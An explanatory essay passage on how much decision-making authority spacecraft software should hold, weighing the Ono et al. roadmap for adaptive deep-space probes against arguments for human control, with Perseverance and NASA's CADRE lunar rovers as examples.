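Levels are still useful because an agency buying a spacecraft needs a short way to state what it wants. The European levels work reasonably well if engineers apply them to one function at a time. Some scales also account for who does what. A well-known one by Mica Endsley and David Kaber has ten levels, based on whether a person or a computer monitors the situation, generates the options, selects one and carries it out. A single number would be less informative about Perseverance's two AI-planned drives than a description of who did each task. A model generated the route, people corrected and approved it, and AutoNav carried it out.

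Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) still suggest a single scale in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a roadmap for spacecraft that adapt after launch. Their "System Adaptivity Level" runs from 1 to 10. At level 1, a part tolerates a stated change in its surroundings. At level 5, it can serve quite different objectives, and at level 10 it can take on purposes that nobody designed it for. The scale has not yet been precisely defined, but Bradshaw's objection already applies. A probe might cope with extreme cold but be unable to accept a new objective, or the reverse, and a single number would not distinguish the two cases.

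### The case for handing over more

The roadmap came out of a workshop at the California Institute of Technology, and its lead author helped develop Perseverance's path-planning software. It starts with how NASA explored Mars, sending 22 missions over several decades, each building on what earlier ones had found. This approach worked because Mars is six to eight months away and a launch opportunity comes every 26 months. Saturn's moons are about ten years away, so exploring them the same way would take centuries.

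Ono and colleagues want a single spacecraft to do the work of a series of missions. It would first survey an unknown world, then form hypotheses and choose new measurements to test them. In one of their concepts, the spacecraft would reach the surface of Saturn's moon Enceladus about 13 years after launch, explore it for a year and a half, and then descend into the ocean beneath the ice for six months.

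People on the ground would struggle to direct all this. The farther away a spacecraft is, the more slowly it can return data, and the rate often drops further when something breaks, which is when engineers need the data most. The roadmap concludes that the only way past this limit is to "transfer the decision-making authorities from the ground operations to onboard intelligence". It compares the software to a doctoral student who depends on advisers at first and gradually becomes an independent researcher.

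That goes well beyond anything flying now. Perseverance's planner has run the rover for hundreds of sols, but it schedules activities that people have listed. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that engineers on Earth still check the arm's movements for collisions, and that it took 39 sols of analysis and commanding to free Opportunity from its sand ripple. They are less careful in presenting AEGIS as an example of software that detects anomalies, since it looks for rocks that fit a description.

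The strength of the argument from distance depends on the destination. A signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune. The roadmap proposes a spacecraft that would repeatedly fly past Neptune's moon Triton and steer through its plumes. Software would have to do the final aiming, because the spacecraft could see the target clearly only when it was too late for Earth to help, as happened with DART at Dimorphos. But the roadmap also says that a plume might last for many months, which would give people time between flybys to decide which plume to sample and what to look for. The spacecraft would have to make those scientific choices itself only if the plume were short-lived.

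The argument is strongest for the Oort cloud, a vast region of icy bodies that astronomers think surrounds the solar system. Its inner edge may lie 2,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth does. A signal would take more than 11 days to get there, so a spacecraft flying past a body could not wait the three weeks or more it would take to ask Earth for advice and get an answer.

Supporters of more autonomy can point to the sols when Perseverance's team has too little data to plan some kinds of work. Better onboard decisions could recover part of that lost time.

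Operating cost is a weaker argument for autonomy, because people in the industry disagree about it. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals in November 2023, each from a different company. One said that autonomy built now would pay off heavily later, and that companies otherwise have to train staff for rare events. Another said that developing it means "spending $100 to save a nickel", and that people are the cheapest computers available.

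Both may be right about their own projects. Suppose a new function costs $10 million to develop and test, and saves each mission $1 million a year in staff costs. One mission would need ten years to recover the money, but five missions sharing the software would need two. Several interviewees said that autonomy was worth paying for when a company could reuse it.

### The case for restraint

Distance makes contact with a spacecraft rare and also makes the spacecraft very hard to replace. If Perseverance had failed, NASA could have sent another rover within a few years, but the roadmap puts any second mission to Neptune decades after the first.

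Suppose a mission would return 100 equally valuable observations under control from Earth and 125 with more independent software. The extra independence is worthwhile if it adds less than a 20% chance of losing the spacecraft on arrival, since 0.8 × 125 = 100. If the 25 extra observations are worth only half as much as the others, the limit falls to about 11%. Because the spacecraft flies only once, engineers cannot measure this risk directly, though they can estimate it from simulations.

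Testing is the hardest part of the problem. Ono and colleagues accept that nobody can test every behaviour of an adaptive spacecraft. They would test it in many representative situations and use other software to search for rare failures. They compare this to qualifying pilots, who must fly acceptably within set limits. The comparison is imperfect because examiners have seen thousands of pilots succeed and fail, while a new kind of spacecraft has no such history. Some of the spacecraft's software would also keep learning during the mission, so it would no longer be the version engineers had tested.

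The roadmap's other answer is to test some abilities in flight, shortly before the mission needs them. According to the roadmap, this suits a rover, which can go slowly, but not a flyby, where the software must be right the first time. The roadmap's own Triton mission depends on flybys. It could perhaps use the early, distant ones as rehearsals, with people checking each result before letting the spacecraft go closer.

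Weak onboard computers are another reason for caution, though probably a temporary one. One of Smith's interviewees said that little high-performance hardware is available for use in orbit, so people have to make the complicated decisions. Another expected newer chips to run previously impractical software. Perseverance has already benefited a good deal from one fast commercial chip left over from its helicopter.

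The interviewees also worried about the consequences of failure, and several planned to start new machines under close human control and loosen it as data came in. JPL introduced Perseverance's planner in much the same way. But the interviewees saw risks in human control too. One feared that operators would take over and use up all the propellant. Another described a company that let people abort an operation to build their trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger.

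Smith and colleagues offer useful evidence of how such people reason, but five interviews are too few to show how common each view is. The interviews lasted 30 minutes to an hour, and one researcher sorted the answers into themes. Most of the interviewees were managers or executives, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. Operators might judge the software and their own interventions differently.

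The abort example shows that giving the ground a stop button does not settle the question of control, because controllers can do harm by using it at the wrong moment.

On present evidence, the case for letting software choose a mission's objectives is convincing only when an opportunity would disappear before people could respond. The roadmap acknowledges that people on the ground have directed most successful adaptations so far. When the Cassini probe found a plume at Enceladus, its operators had time to decide to fly the probe through it, which they did at several distances. For many other surprises, operators could send conditional instructions in advance, such as sampling a plume if there is one and mapping the surface if there isn't. Ono and colleagues rightly reply that nobody can list every case, but a spacecraft can often record an unlisted case and wait for instructions.

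### CADRE and commands to a team

CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) is a NASA experiment meant to show that three small lunar rovers can gather data together without direct commands from controllers on Earth. The experiment also includes a base station and a camera system. Controllers would give the team a task, such as exploring an area, and its software would divide the work among the rovers.

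The rovers will use cameras and ground-penetrating radar to map the ground in three dimensions. According to NASA JPL, they will work in the Moon's Reiner Gamma region during the daylight of one lunar day, about 14 Earth days. Their software grew out of an earlier JPL project with shoebox-sized folding robots.

The CADRE rovers had not flown by mid-November 2026. JPL prepared them for shipping in January 2025, and NASA JPL's *NASA's Mini Rover Team Is Packed for Lunar Journey* gave a launch window that extended into early 2026. Their lander, Intuitive Machines' IM-3, has since slipped by about a year, and the company now aims for March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that the company links added costs on the mission to schedule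 delays and to waiting for its own relay satellite. The delay is therefore not evidence against the rovers' software.

If CADRE works, it will support the argument for autonomy based on operating cost more than the one based on distance. One of Smith's interviewees said that directing a large fleet by hand would take thousands of people, and sending commands to a whole team avoids that. But the Moon is only seconds away by radio, so controllers can step in almost immediately if the rovers get into trouble. The most useful result would be a record of how often controllers had to take over a single rover, and why.
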